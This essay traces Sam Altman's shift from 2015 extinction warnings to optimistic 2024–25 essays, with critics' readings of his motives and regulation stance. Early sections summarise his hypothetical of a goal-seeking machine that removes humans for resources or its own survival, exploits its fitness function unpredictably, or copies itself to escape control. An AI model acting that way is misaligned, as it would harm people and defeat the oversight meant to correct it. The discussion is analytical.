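# Critics' readings of Sam Altman's shift from AI-extinction warnings to techno-optimism

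## What Altman wrote about superintelligence between 2015 and 2025

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for machines more capable than humans, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His 2024 and 2025 essays, which use the term "superintelligence," are closer to techno-optimism, the view that faster technological progress is the main route to human welfare. In 2026 he was calling for limits again. Some commentators read these shifts as salesmanship or as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Others see a sincere change of mind, or no change at all.

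Altman came to AI from startups. He co-founded Loopt, which was among the first companies Y Combinator funded in the summer of 2005 and which Green Dot bought in 2012. Y Combinator invests small sums in large numbers of young companies. By the time of its *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), Altman was president of Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI, which he had helped found in December 2015. OpenAI's *Our principles* gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary, including Altman's own.

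### The argument of 2015

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog in 2015, some months before OpenAI existed. He thought a few other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen than superhuman machine intelligence, but he doubted they would kill everyone and said people already feared most of them.

Altman argued that a machine with a goal could kill people without hating them, because most goals, if one thinks about them for long enough, could make use of resources that humans are using now. A machine whose goal was to preserve itself might also do better with no humans around. He compared this to hand washing, since people bear bacteria no ill will and just want them out of the way. He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

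This could happen without anyone choosing a murderous goal. Programmers usually give a learning program a "fitness function," a measure it tries to maximize. Altman expected that someone would eventually try "survive and reproduce." Even if no one did, survival would be a useful step toward many other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he wrote, he had learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways no one predicted, so a harmless-looking instruction offers little protection.

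Altman argued that machine intelligence threatens the species because of how fast it could develop. He described its progress as a double exponential, in which human-written programs and computing power improve exponentially and self-improving software will too. (Multiplying two exponential trends only gives a steeper exponential, so he presumably meant that self-improvement would raise the growth rate itself, which is required for a true double exponential of the form e^(e^t).) He wrote that progress on such a curve may look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical," and that things could get out of control very quickly. In parentheses in the same sentence, he allowed that the change could instead be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening."

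Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) could be ten years away or one hundred, because no one understands human intelligence well enough to know how close we are to replicating it, and it might turn out to be a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power. He wrote that surviving SMI "may not be possible." One of his favorite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien civilizations, was that biological intelligence always ends up building machines that wipe it out.

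The post argues from how optimization works and contains no probabilities or experiments. Its argument depends on the machine being able to act on the world at scale, which Altman mostly took for granted. He conceded that machines able to build killer robots without human help were probably still somewhat far away.

The remedy came in a second post. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* Altman asked the US government, and all other governments, to regulate the development of SMI. He wanted a new agency for the job, because he thought Washington had lost the trust of the technology industry. The rules were to cover both deliberate misuse and accidents, and he made five proposals:

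1. Governments should observe progress. They should look for groups anywhere in the world that are training, or getting help from, significant machine intelligence, and companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to disclose their methods.
2. Past a certain checkpoint, developers should work under safeguards. His examples were computers with no network connection, human intervention at every round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
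3. The first SMI should have built-in operating rules: do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, detect other SMI projects without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that comply should get generous research funding, above all for safety work.
5. Governments should start on a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could see was "the human/machine merge."

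Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules. He thought governments often over-regulated technology and wanted these rules to slow innovation as little as possible, though he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would make American companies lose their lead. He thought SMI was probably still decades away. He wrote that it could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that in his opinion this "is not the default case." He singled out Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, among the people he thanked for reading drafts.

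Few people in technology took the subject seriously at the time, which plainly annoyed Altman. *Technology predictions*, another of his 2015 posts, lists famously wrong forecasts by experts and ends with the view, which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people," that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous."

### From a joke to a signed statement, 2015 to 2023

That June, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference, Altman made a remark that people have quoted ever since. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* includes "sort of" before "lead," which makes the remark sound more like a joke. But he took the danger seriously enough to say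 in the same interview that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that this was four orders of magnitude more than the grant program of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

In February 2023, Altman wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond* as head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three months earlier. The essay retains much of the alarm in his 2015 writing. He noted that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential." An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. He also warned that a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not pursue what people want it to, "could cause grievous harm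 to the world."

Altman added a new strategy, iterative deployment, which meant releasing successive AI systems so that society and developers could learn from each one. OpenAI would release less powerful systems first to avoid a situation in which humanity has "one shot to get it right." A gradual transition would give people time to adapt and governments time to put regulation in place. Altman also wrote that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is easier to make safe if it is slower. He still expected the last stages to go quickly, and said developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

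In the same text, Altman called for independent audits before the release of new systems, public standards for when to stop a training run, and insight for major governments into training runs above a certain scale. He thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted.

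In May 2023, the month he testified to the US Senate, Altman signed a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories. The declaration proposed no policy, and Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, counted more than 300 signatories and noted that it set no specific goal beyond opening up discussion.

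### Four essays, September 2024 to June 2025

Altman's tone was very different sixteen months later in *The Intelligence Age*, posted on September 23, 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)"; three thousand days is a little over eight years. He gave this estimate because deep learning, the method behind current AI, had worked and kept getting predictably better with more computing power and data. He wrote that "we will solve" the remaining technical problems. He expected everyone to eventually have a personal team of AI experts, and triumphs such as "fixing the climate" to become commonplace. He also mentioned "extremely high-stakes challenges" and disruption in the labor market, and warned that if the world built too little infrastructure, people would fight wars over AI and it would become mostly a tool for the rich. This last danger comes from having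 too little AI, unlike the one he feared in 2015.

*Reflections* followed on the evening of January 5, 2025, California time. Much of it is company history, including the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023, which he called a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to superintelligence. His main safety argument for the company's course was that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, let society adapt, and learn from what happens. He had already described the company as "believers in incremental deployment strategies" when it launched its image generator DALL•E 2 in April 2022. He said in *Reflections* that OpenAI's vision would stay the same while its tactics evolved, and admitted that at the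 start nobody there had expected to need a product business or so much capital.

The February 9 essay, *Three Observations*, is mostly about economics. Altman called AGI a "weakly defined term" and used it for systems that handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, a lower bar than the "generally smarter than humans" he used in 2023. His first observation is that a model's intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up requires multiplying the resources again. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the value to society of each equal step grows faster than exponentially, and so faster than the cost, which is why he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. That conclusion depends on the third observation, for which he offered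 no data.

In *Three Observations*, Altman treated safety as one side of a trade-off. He expected it to require some unpopular limits, but he wanted to lean toward "individual empowerment" as AGI came closer, because he saw authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance as the other likely path. He again justified early and frequent releases as a way to let society and the technology "co-evolve."

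Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on June 10, 2025. The singularity originally meant runaway growth of machine intelligence through self-improvement. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the word with a 2005 book. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman applied the word to something slower. He opened by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

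Altman forecast systems that figure out novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, with intelligence and energy becoming "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also thought the world would get richer so fast that people could consider previously unthinkable policies. He suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

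### The 2015 posts and the 2025 essay compared

In 2015 Altman described a process that tended toward disaster unless humanity managed to steer it to a good outcome. *The Gentle Singularity* describes a process already heading toward a good outcome, provided that people do the necessary work. Altman calls the safety challenges serious and makes alignment the first of his two steps, but he does not say what happens if that step fails. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, whereas in 2015 it was a machine that wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal. None of the four essays from 2024 and 2025 mentions human extinction or returns to the argument of *Machine intelligence, part 1* to say which step of it he no longer believes.

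Altman says more about speed. He now describes progress as "one smooth curve" rather than a double exponential, and says it looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is a fair description of an ordinary exponential, which looks the same from every point and so never has a moment of takeoff. As evidence, he argues that something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild in 2020, yet living through those five years felt manageable. The gradual case, which he had put in parentheses ten years earlier, is now his main forecast. But he still includes the mechanism behind the sudden case, calling current AI research tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagining a decade of research done in a year, or in a month.

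Iterative deployment, the one safety reason Altman gives repeatedly, works only if change is gradual. Releasing systems early does address part of his 2015 worry, because if programs meet their goals in unforeseen ways, it is better to find that out with a weak system than with a strong one. It helps much less if progress becomes extremely fast, since the first serious failure could then come from a system too capable to correct. In the 2023 text, Altman accounted for this by making continued deployment depend on the balance of risks, but *The Gentle Singularity* has no such condition.

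Altman's position changed most on the role of governments. Although he said from the start that he disliked heavy regulation, he called for a new agency, inspections and compulsory safeguards in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, and for audits and government insight into training runs in 2023. In June 2025 he proposed none of these, and asked only that society begin a conversation about the "broad bounds" within which users should have a lot of freedom. He had already asked for "extremely wide bounds" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but alongside specific checks on developers.

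Altman's idea of the merge has changed least. In 2015 he presented it as the most optimistic version of coexistence, to be worked out later within a framework that governments would provide. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly," as part of the smooth curve, and treated it as a personal choice. Some people, he wrote, will probably decide to "plug in," while many will go on living much as before. He does not define the merge in any of these texts, but he comes closest when he mentions uploading people into computers (2015) and high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces (2025).

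## How critics read his warnings and his calls for regulation, 2015 to 2025

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and now runs a competing AI company, has made the most serious accusation about the 2015 warnings, that Altman did not mean them. Musk alleges that Altman echoed Musk's fears to get his money and name for a new lab.

### Musk's lawsuit and the 2015 emails

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024. In the complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), his lawyers quoted the opening of *Machine intelligence, part 1* and wrote that Altman had "purported to share" Musk's concerns about AGI. They went further that August in a federal complaint, also called *Musk v. Altman* (2024), where they called the nonprofit's ideals "the hook for Altman's long con" and alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" to obtain free start-up capital and help with recruiting.

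The dates are consistent with this reading. Altman published his first post in February 2015. According to the federal complaint, he approached Musk in early March about a joint open letter asking the US government to regulate AI, and proposed a lab in May. The warning came shortly before any request to Musk that the complaint describes. There is also a simpler explanation for why the two men sounded alike, which a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* pointed out: both had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

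The emails between Altman and Musk in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* look more like a business proposal than a warning. On May 25 Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI." The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. He added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation."

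A month later he sent details. He proposed that Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself govern the lab, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement." He hoped Musk would come by about once a month to talk to the team, but said that public support alone would help with recruiting. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

That June email is awkward for Altman because he thought the open letter on regulation should wait until the lab was under way, when he could release it with a message like "now that we are doing this." He offered to leave Musk's name off and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. The federal complaint says the letter was published on October 28, about six weeks before OpenAI's public launch. Within four months of publicly asking governments to regulate, Altman was timing his next request around his own project.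 That shows a good sense of publicity, but he may still have wanted the rules. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He would have had little reason to offer this if he was only pretending, unless he was doing so for Musk's benefit.

Altman might have been faking his fears. He never admits this in his emails to Musk, but he would have been unlikely to tell a donor he was trying to win over. The emails are better evidence of what he thought would persuade Musk, which was mainly the prospect of beating Google.

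OpenAI (2024) first answered Musk in March with *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a longer reply, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which used messages from 2017 to argue that Musk had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company, demanded majority equity and full control of it, and left when the others refused. It also cited a November 2015 email in which Musk already doubted the nonprofit structure. This evidence seriously weakens Musk's portrayal of himself as a deceived philanthropist, but it does not address whether Altman believed his own blog post.

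The court did not settle that either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. It reached its verdict in two hours, after three weeks of testimony (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk promised to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

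### What his biographers say about 2015

The journalist Karen Hao reaches a conclusion close to Musk's but applies it to Musk too. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it. She told Big Think that she used to think OpenAI had started with good intentions and later gone wrong, but now thinks Altman and Musk had an "egotistical motive" from the start. In her view, they disliked Google's dominance of AI, wanted to dominate it themselves, and came up with a good story about why this was right.

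Hao gave the practical side of the argument in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. In her account, Altman was late to the field and could not match Google's money, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract researchers and public goodwill. She opens her book with a line Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, that the most successful people "build religions." He added that the best way to do that seemed to be to build a company.

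The emails partly support her. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Altman reported that the new recruits were telling each other that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, did not have "do the right thing" on its side. But Altman did not rely on the mission alone. That same morning he had asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers.

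I read Hao's argument as being about what the talk of doom did for OpenAI, not as a claim that nobody there was afraid. Such talk can help a company recruit staff whether or not the speaker believes it. Hao says she once took it for mere rhetoric, but changed her mind after meeting people whose voices shook as they described AI killing their families.

Keach Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, better explains where Altman's interest in AI came from. An excerpt, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), traces his turn toward "hard tech," including AI, to the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated. Thiel and Altman also talked about DeepMind's progress. This suggests that Altman had an ambition to build things, which could easily have coexisted with his fear of AI.

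### Licenses for future systems, exemptions for present ones

In 2023 critics' suspicion shifted from Altman's fundraising to his politics. On May 16 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape human control, and for audits by independent experts.

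Altman was less forthcoming about extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the opening sentence of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was using fear of extinction to promote regulation, because he did not repeat his warning even when a senator read it to him before a national audience. Some people who worry about extinction thought he was playing the danger down.

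Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without such rules, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits."

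Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics and regulation, criticized that exemption in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She argued that talk of AGI and superintelligence was misdirection, and that Altman was asking governments to leave ordinary AI products alone. Companies making those products would face no audits to check that they followed good practice and no licensing to check that their staff were qualified. She also thought the heavy rules above the threshold would suit Altman, since the leading company could most easily comply with them. In a later note she compared this to digging a "moat" around the largest firms.

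Bryson reads more into the exemption than the text supports. It exempted smaller projects only from the regime proposed for superintelligence, not from product law, and the proposal also included a statement that the risks of current AI needed attention. The exemption also weakens the simplest version of the regulatory-capture charge, because a company trying to burden small competitors with paperwork would not normally ask to spare them.

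But she was right about which systems the rules would cover. Altman and his colleagues were worried about systems with "power beyond any technology yet created," which by definition excluded everything OpenAI was then selling, including GPT-4. They proposed strict rules for systems nobody had yet, but nothing comparable for the products people were already using.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits this pattern. Citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission, Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed officials in 2022 over the EU's AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk," a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not apply the label to them, but it added some duties for makers of "foundation models," the large systems on which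 other products run. OpenAI said it had explained its approach to safety at policymakers' request. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

When Altman told senators he wanted regulation, OpenAI had already lobbied to lighten the requirements of the most advanced AI law then under discussion. That matters for judging his appeals to governments, even though companies often lobby against particular duties and OpenAI may have been right that a general-purpose model is only as risky as its use.

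### The reply to the "conspiracy" theory

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the broader theory that large technology companies promote fear of extinction to make their products look powerful and to distract from the harm they already do. He argued that if the fear served these companies' interests, their leaders should be spreading it, but they mostly do the opposite. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped. Among current heads of the biggest firms, Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI could end humanity.

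This argument works well against the claim of an industry-wide conspiracy, but much less well against the claim about one start-up. OpenAI had no customers in 2015, so a frightening story could do more for it than for an established company like Microsoft. A reader objected along these lines, arguing that Altman's behavior fits someone who hyped the risk to get support and stopped once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more from the hype than anyone. He still guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015, since *Superintelligence* was new and the view was not a surprising one for him.

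Lovely also dates the change in tone earlier than the essays do. Shortly before OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He had signed the statement on extinction risk six months before. The two are compatible, since someone can think extinction is unlikely and still want governments to prevent it. Lovely attributes the change to the pressure that investors, lawyers and, above all, the threat of regulation put on AI founders as their companies grew. He says their opinions may also have changed as they watched the technology develop.

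Altman sent an AI safety researcher a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. After the essay came out in February 2023, the researcher published his comments next to the final wording. He complained that Altman had cut or rephrased sentences so that they fit more people's views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on what mattered.

The main disagreement was over iterative deployment. The researcher did not think that releasing a series of weak systems would help with having only one chance to get a powerful one right. He said the idea struck him as a rationalization for continuing the exciting work of making AI more capable. Altman kept the argument in the essay. The researcher also objected that another idea would basically not work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, and Altman deleted that sentence.

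In Altman's favor, the promise to "operate as if these risks are existential" was already in the draft, and he kept it word for word. The researcher welcomed it, though he doubted that OpenAI would live up to it. He also blamed himself for being too polite for Altman to see how deeply they disagreed. Still, his account is some of the better evidence about how Altman writes, because he had read both versions and shared the fear that Bryson thought was a distraction. It suggests caution in treating small changes of wording in Altman's essays as changes of belief, since some may just be edits to put off fewer readers.

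### From licensing to a "light touch"

Altman's change on regulation is much easier to document. In 2023 he proposed a licensing agency for AI. He returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous."

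Cruz asked a leading question, and licensing the development of very powerful systems is not quite the same as requiring government approval for every release. But an agency that can refuse or withdraw a license does give a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say in reply which form he still supported. He asked for a single, light-touch federal approach and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules.

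By then OpenAI had already fought a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that rules for the most serious AI risks should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, and that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state, since it applied to any company doing business there. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI over safety concerns, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that some had been proposed. Governor Gavin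 Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

I think the two former employees had the stronger argument. SB 1047 did not require a license, so it was less demanding than what Altman had proposed in 2023, and he had specifically requested the outside audits it did require. One could reasonably oppose the bill as badly drafted, but Kwon's main objection was that California was passing it rather than the federal government.

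That objection has some merit. Altman was already proposing national or international rules in 2015 and 2023, and complying with many different state laws is hard, especially for small companies. The federal government also has security expertise that states lack. But this doesn't fully explain why OpenAI stopped asking the federal government for binding rules. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's planned AI Action Plan, it instead proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry, with relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It justified this mainly by citing competition with China. That August it asked Newsom to treat companies as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had agreed to work with the federal government's AI testing center.

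Altman had never been enthusiastic about regulation, and in 2015 he wanted it to slow innovation as little as possible. He made an exception for superhuman machine intelligence because, as VentureBeat quoted him, regulation is "definitely a good thing when the survival of humanity is in question." In 2025, OpenAI still generally disliked regulation but had dropped most of that exception.

This is also a problem for the critics who accused him of regulatory capture. If he had wanted licenses to keep competitors out, he should have kept asking for them while OpenAI was ahead. Critics could answer that licenses no longer looked useful for that purpose, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January 2025 that no American license could have held back. They could also answer that he may have asked for licenses in 2023 because he expected Congress to do nothing, so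 asking carried little risk. There is little direct evidence for either answer.

We can't tell from the lobbying record whether Altman stopped being afraid. He may have decided that the danger was smaller than he had thought, or that a Chinese lead was a bigger one, or he may just have been protecting his company. His May 2015 email to Musk makes the question harder, because he already believed then that nobody could stop AI and that the sensible response was to build it first. Someone who believes that can sincerely fear extinction and still oppose any rule that slows his own lab down.

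## How critics and defenders read the optimistic essays of 2024 and 2025

Some critics who suspected Altman in 2023 of exaggerating the dangers of AI said after his optimistic essays that he was exaggerating its benefits. Gary Marcus thinks the technology industry does both for the same reason. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, a book excerpt published six days before *The Intelligence Age*, Marcus (2024) wrote that companies overpromise because investors reward it. He added that talk of imminent doom also helps, since it makes AI sound smarter than it is.

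### Marcus's charge of hype

Hours after *The Gentle Singularity* appeared, Marcus wrote on X that Altman kept making "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep," and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. Holmes ran Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, which collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about its technology.

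Altman responded publicly, and Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, quotes him as saying he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest." Altman pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world. Marcus replied that he would be praising OpenAI if Altman had not helped overstate what the technology could do now and in the near future.

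Altman's answer addresses the Holmes comparison fairly well, because anyone could try ChatGPT and see that it worked. It does not support his promises, since a popular product is weak evidence for a forecast about superintelligence. Some of his claims about the present were also weakly supported. He wrote that scientists were already saying AI made them two or three times more productive, and the economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not risen to match. Wages can lag far behind productivity, so Hanson's question does not refute the claim, but Altman offered only the scientists' own impressions as evidence.

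In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called the essay a classic example of Altman's futurism, in which he hypes the promise of AGI while "downplaying its arrival." That combination is convenient for someone selling AI because it makes the product sound enormous while minimizing the disruption.

In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus called GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, "an immense disappointment" and said Altman was now retreating, first by saying that nobody really knew what AGI was and then by conceding that AI might be in a bubble. The first remark was not a retreat, because Altman had already called AGI a "weakly defined term" in February 2025. The remark about a bubble is better evidence for Marcus, though a pure salesman would have avoided making it.

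### The forecast of "novel insights" in 2026

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that Altman and Dario Amodei were at least making "very bold, very testable predictions." The date for one of them, Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026, has now arrived.

The first good candidate came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus called this "clearly impressive" and then listed what OpenAI had not disclosed, including how many attempts had failed. He also published comments from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who explained that most people working on the conjecture had believed it and so had tried to prove it. The model instead kept applying known techniques to disprove it. The result was new, but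 it arguably depended more on sustained effort than on insight.

That argument became much harder to make in the autumn. In September AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, and on October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, but he credited the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them.

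Three weeks later, OpenAI announced results on the Kakeya conjecture (a central problem in geometry and analysis), the Exponential Time Hypothesis (an assumption about how hard certain computing problems are), and quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding.

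Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had made it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. Volunteers compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard formal statement and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

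Altman's forecast of "novel insights" came true. He did not say that they would come from OpenAI or that anyone would make money from them. He also never defined the term, so a critic could still demand more. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, conceded that its model "isn't building new branches of mathematics." But few human mathematicians do that.

Marcus accepted the Riemann result as "truly, genuinely amazing" but raised several objections to the conclusions people were drawing from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. AI mathematics does not generally involve such guidance, though this proof did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of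 OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. It was too early to expect a list, because he was writing two days after the proof's release and its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities expected to find new ideas in it and looked forward to mathematicians explaining them.

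Marcus's complaint about disclosure holds up better. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had described its October method only vaguely and given no failure rate. These omissions don't affect whether the forecast came true, because a correct proof is still correct if other attempts failed. But buyers and investors would want the missing information to judge how reliable and expensive the system is.

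OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the part of quantum field theory that describes the strong nuclear force, also showed the value of outside scrutiny. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish the company's claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on.

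Marcus's other surviving point is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Mathematicians can check a proof by machine, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success that most work lacks, and Lean has a huge library of formalized mathematics. He compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which in his view did not generalize to much else. In September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same comparison in Scientific American to convey how large the change was. Both can be right, since Deep Blue transformed expectations of machines even though it could only play chess. But the analogy poorly fits systems that also write software and answer ordinary questions, and mathematics alone can't settle how far their abilities extend.

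The hype charge is therefore narrower than it was in June 2025. Marcus can no longer cite this forecast as an example of a promise too big to keep, but he has good grounds for asking for failure rates and for refusing to infer profits or general intelligence from theorems.

### The essays and OpenAI's fundraising

In an excerpt from his book, Marcus suggests a financial motive for the promises. "Hype often equates more or less directly to cash," he wrote. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $86 billion, although it had never made a profit. He guessed that people would someday see the company as the WeWork of AI, referring to the office-rental firm whose valuation collapsed.

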